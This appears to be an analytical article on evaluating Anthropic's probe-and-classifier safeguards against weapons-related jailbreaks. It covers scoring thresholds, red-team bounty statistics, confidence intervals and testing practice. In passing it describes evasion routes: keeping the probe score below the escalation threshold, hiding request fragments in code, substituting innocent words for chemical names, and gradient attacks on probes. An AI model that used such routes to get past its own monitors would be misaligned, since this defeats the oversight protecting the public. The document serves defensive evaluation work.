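For live testing, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues combined a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a separate classifier, which they made by fine-tuning the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe scores every exchange while the model writes its answer. If the score exceeds a first threshold, the system sends the exchange to the classifier and combines the two scores:

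z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

The system refuses the exchange if this final score is above a second threshold.

Suppose the first threshold is −3 and the second is 0. An exchange that scores −1 on the probe and +2 on the classifier gets a final score of 0.35, so the system blocks it. An exchange that scores +1 on the probe and −2 on the classifier gets −0.35 and passes. An exchange that scores −4 on the probe also passes, because the classifier never runs on it. Attackers can therefore succeed by pushing the probe's score below the first threshold or the final score below the second.

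The December 2025 trial was a shadow deployment, in which a safeguard typically scores real traffic without acting on it. The system flagged 0.05% of the traffic. Out of every million exchanges, the probe escalated 55,000 and the second stage flagged 500 of those, clearing about 99%. Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The two rates are nearly the same only if harmful queries are very rare.

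The red-teamers could send prompts to the guarded model but had no access to its weights. They had to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a bounty of up to $35,000. An answer counted if the grading model scored it at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards. An attack was a high-risk vulnerability if it met this standard on more than five questions, and a universal jailbreak if it did so on all eight.

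This is a much stricter definition of success than the joint success rate. A strategy that obtained full answers to five questions would not count as a high-risk vulnerability. That makes sense if the attacker is a novice who needs help with many steps of a long process, which is the threat Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe, but it would be the wrong measure for a harm that needs only one answer.

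### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

The red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare these results with campaigns against three earlier systems, none of which used a probe. The last-generation system used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The exchange classifier read each answer together with its prompt, and the two-stage system put a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one.

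The intervals in the table are calculated from the published counts and explained below.

| System | Model protected | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | 95% interval | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% |
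| Two-stage | Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% |

The system with the probe has the lowest observed rate, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues call its results the strongest robustness of the four. But a count of one is a very imprecise measurement. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of finding exactly k when the average is λ is

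e^(−λ) λ^k / k!.

When one vulnerability is found, the upper end of the 95% interval is the average number of vulnerabilities at which finding one or none would have a probability of 2.5%. Solving e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025 gives λ = 5.57. The lower end is the average at which finding one or more would have a probability of 2.5%, which is 0.025. Dividing both by 198 gives a range from about 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, with the upper end more than 200 times the lower one.

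This range overlaps most of the last-generation system's, which runs from 0.010 to 0.032. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare the counts directly. The two campaigns found 14 vulnerabilities in total, and the newer system received 22% of the attempts. If both systems had the same true rate, the newer one would have had one vulnerability or none about 15% of the time. The counts suggest an improvement but don't establish it, because they are compatible with a rate for the newer system anywhere from 150 times lower than the last generation's to 1.8 times higher.

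The comparison with the two-stage system is even less informative. At that system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is not surprising.

The evidence that reading prompts and answers together helps is somewhat stronger. The three systems that do so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If their true rate were the same as the last generation's, 8 or fewer would occur about 4% of the time. But nobody planned this comparison in advance, and it pools three different systems.

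### What finding nothing can show

A campaign that finds no successes still leaves a range of possible rates. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If 200 attack attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is 1.5%. The same limit applies to the false-alarm rate if 200 harmless prompts trigger no false alarms. To support a claim that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, about 3,000 attempts would all have to fail.

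Red-teamers found no universal jailbreaks in the 198,000 attempts on the system with the probe, compared with four in 695,000 attempts on the last-generation system. By the same calculation as before, 198,000 attempts at the older system's rate would produce 1.1 on average and none 32% of the time. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that the new system is more resistant to universal jailbreaks.

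### Why the real uncertainty is larger

These calculations treat each attempt as an independent trial, but red-teamers work on a strategy, change it after each failure and try again. The 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours come to one every 32 seconds, so many were probably small variations on the same idea. A vulnerability also counts as high-risk only if it gets the model to answer at least six questions, which usually takes several prompts. The number of distinct strategies or people would be a better estimate of the sample size, but the paper reports neither.

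One skilled person can also find several related vulnerabilities. If the 13 in the last-generation system came from only five independent discoveries, using five as the count and keeping the observed rate the same would widen the interval from 0.010–0.032 to roughly 0.006–0.044. Evaluators can account for this by publishing results per person and per strategy, then estimating the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole people, with all their attempts, and recalculating the rate each time.

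Hours aren't a precise measure of effort either. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimated them by counting the five-minute periods in which each person used the system, which leaves out long periods of thinking or work on other models. For the first programme, Sharma, Tong and colleagues corrected a similar estimate using the hours participants reported and arrived at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

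The paper notes that the fastest discovery of a vulnerability in the new system took 30 hours, longer than the fastest for any other system. This comparison is less informative than it looks because the new system had only one discovery. The fastest of 13 discoveries would tend to be quicker than a single discovery even if both systems were equally hard to break. The average discovery time was 33 hours for the two-stage system and 30 hours for the new one.

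Changes between the campaigns add uncertainty that statistical intervals do not capture. The systems protected different models, although Cunningham, Wei and colleagues argue that this matters little because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. Before the last two campaigns, they replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum bounty, and began giving red-teamers test questions with the grading criteria. The extra help and money should have made the newer systems easier to break, which makes the low counts more impressive. The new questions could have made the systems either easier or harder to break, since questions can differ widely in difficulty. In the first programme, red-teamers successfully answered the hardest of ten questions in four reports and the easiest in more than 30.

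The system with the probe also raised about 39% more alarms, refusing 0.050% of production traffic compared with 0.036% for the two-stage system. A stricter threshold could account for some of the probe system's lower vulnerability rate. In an extreme example from Sharma, Tong and colleagues, nobody found a universal jailbreak in their first system during the programme they report, but that system refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website.

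### The system's result is not the probe's

Red-teamers found the single vulnerability in a system that combined a model, a probe and a classifier. The probe's own miss rate can't be calculated from this result, because an attack failed if any of the three stopped it. The paper doesn't report whether the successful attack kept the probe's score below the first threshold or reached the classifier and got past the combined score. The two cases would need different repairs, since a better classifier would not have helped in the first.

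Evaluators can separate the contributions of the model, the probe and the second stage by recording one of four outcomes for each attempt: the model refused, the probe never escalated the exchange, the second stage cleared it, or the second stage blocked it. As in an adaptive test of the monitor alone, they should let the model finish its answers even when the system blocks them.

Such records still can't show how the probe would perform without the classifier, because the red-teamers were trying to beat both. An attacker who faced only the probe might find a weakness that would be useless against the combination. Measuring the probe's own robustness requires a separate campaign against the probe alone, and measuring what it adds requires a third campaign against the system without the probe. All three campaigns should use the same questions, the same alarm rate, and red-teamers of similar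 skill.

There is evidence that the probe improves on the Haiku classifier alone against static attacks. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, and combining the probe and the Haiku classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose the weight for each combination by minimizing attack success on the test data, which favors the combinations. They note that equal weights were close to optimal for this pair, so choosing the weights this way probably had little effect on the result.

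### People and gradients find different weaknesses

Human red-teamers look for strategies that an optimiser wouldn't produce. Some attacked the last-generation system by hiding fragments of a request throughout a long piece of code and asking the model to reassemble it. Others had the model replace the names of chemicals with innocent words, which made the answer look harmless to a classifier without access to the prompt. These discoveries led Anthropic to build classifiers that take both the prompt and the response as input.

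The bounty programme gave nobody the access needed to run a gradient-based search, which can find strings that a person would never think of. Its result therefore applies to skilled people who can only send prompts, but not to an attacker with a stolen copy of the probe.

Anthropic claims in its summary that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. The human red-teaming campaign did not test this claim separately, and the white-box attacks by Bailey and colleagues often got harmful answers past probes on other models. The claim may still hold for attackers who can only type prompts, but a result for the combined system can't confirm it.

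Experts may also find jailbreaks that a bounty programme misses. Participants in the programme found no jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer all the questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. That system had no probe, so this doesn't show that the later system would fail in the same way. Still, a universal jailbreak can exist even after 569,000 attempts have failed to find one. The intervals above can't account for this, because they describe what would happen if similar people repeated similar attempts.

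The paper also thanks the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for red-teaming various versions of the system, but reports no separate results from them. A claim about robustness to expert attackers would need those results, along with details of the access the experts had and how long they worked.

### Attacks on everything around the monitor

Red-teaming a complete system also tests parts that experiments on hidden states would not cover. In the first programme, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma, Tong and colleagues traced it to a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

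The grading was another weak point. The most successful participants mostly reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, or got very long answers that scored points by including a lot of material. Sharma, Tong and colleagues think many of these high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's. Evaluators should therefore have experts read the successful answers, and some of the failed ones, before counting vulnerabilities.

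A monitor also offers no protection on traffic it doesn't control. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which cites Anthropic's own risk report, a setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging for about 50,000 contractors. Nobody had to attack the classifiers to get past them, and a test of the public service would not have revealed the gap. Evaluators should therefore list every route to the model and test each one with a prompt that is certain to trigger the monitor, to check that the alarm leads to blocking and logging.

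### Test again when the model changes

Further training changes the hidden states that a probe reads, and a new model may also have a different number of layers or entries per layer, so developers have to train a new probe, which has its own errors and needs its own threshold. The two main results above come from different probes. The static rate of 1.4% was measured on a probe for Sonnet 4, and the red-team campaign tested one for Sonnet 4.5.

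The rest of the system changes too. A new model may refuse different requests, which changes how many attacks the monitor has to catch. It may also give better answers under a jailbreak. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions under two attacks that disguise requests and answers, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A more capable model might lose less accuracy, so an attack that once produced useless answers could become dangerous even if the monitor still catches it as often.

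Evaluators can start by rerunning the old attacks on the new version, with recalibrated thresholds. These attacks were not adapted to the new probe, so good results only justify moving on to a new adaptive search and live campaign. Small updates may not need as large a campaign, provided the developer specifies in advance which changes trigger which tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the same two-stage design, now used against cyber misuse. A probe escalates traffic it flags as related to cybersecurity, and the probe and a classifier then decide together whether to block it. The system reached the ceiling of Anthropic's test of whether it covers the intended kinds of harm. The card reports robustness testing separately and concludes that jailbreaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

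The card also reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which is a different standard from the six-of-eight rule. "Critical" is the highest of five levels in a draft scale that Anthropic published for cyber jailbreaks. The rating depends on how much an attacker gains, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that is narrow, or that gives little help beyond existing tools, could exist without contradicting the card's statement. The result can't be compared with the finding of one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts.

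Without an agreed definition, people can disagree about whether a system has been broken. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the earlier Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. The definition also has to cover what happens after an alarm. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 passes flagged requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead of ending the conversation, so an evaluator must decide whether a harmful answer from Opus 4.8 counts as a successful attack.

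The September card says that Fable 5.1 has the same safeguards against biological misuse as Fable 5. Anthropic's Transparency Hub says that Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5. A developer can reuse the design, the training data and a separate text classifier across models. But if the safeguards include a probe, its results on one model's hidden states don't carry over to another's, so the developer has to test the new combination.

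Anthropic says that its cyber classifiers might change in response to feedback and experience, even without a new model. Each published result should therefore state the versions of the model, the probe and the classifier, both thresholds, and the dates of testing. Anthropic has also opened a programme through which researchers can report possible jailbreaks in Fable 5. These reports can reveal weaknesses that a fixed campaign missed, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate unless someone also records the failed attempts.
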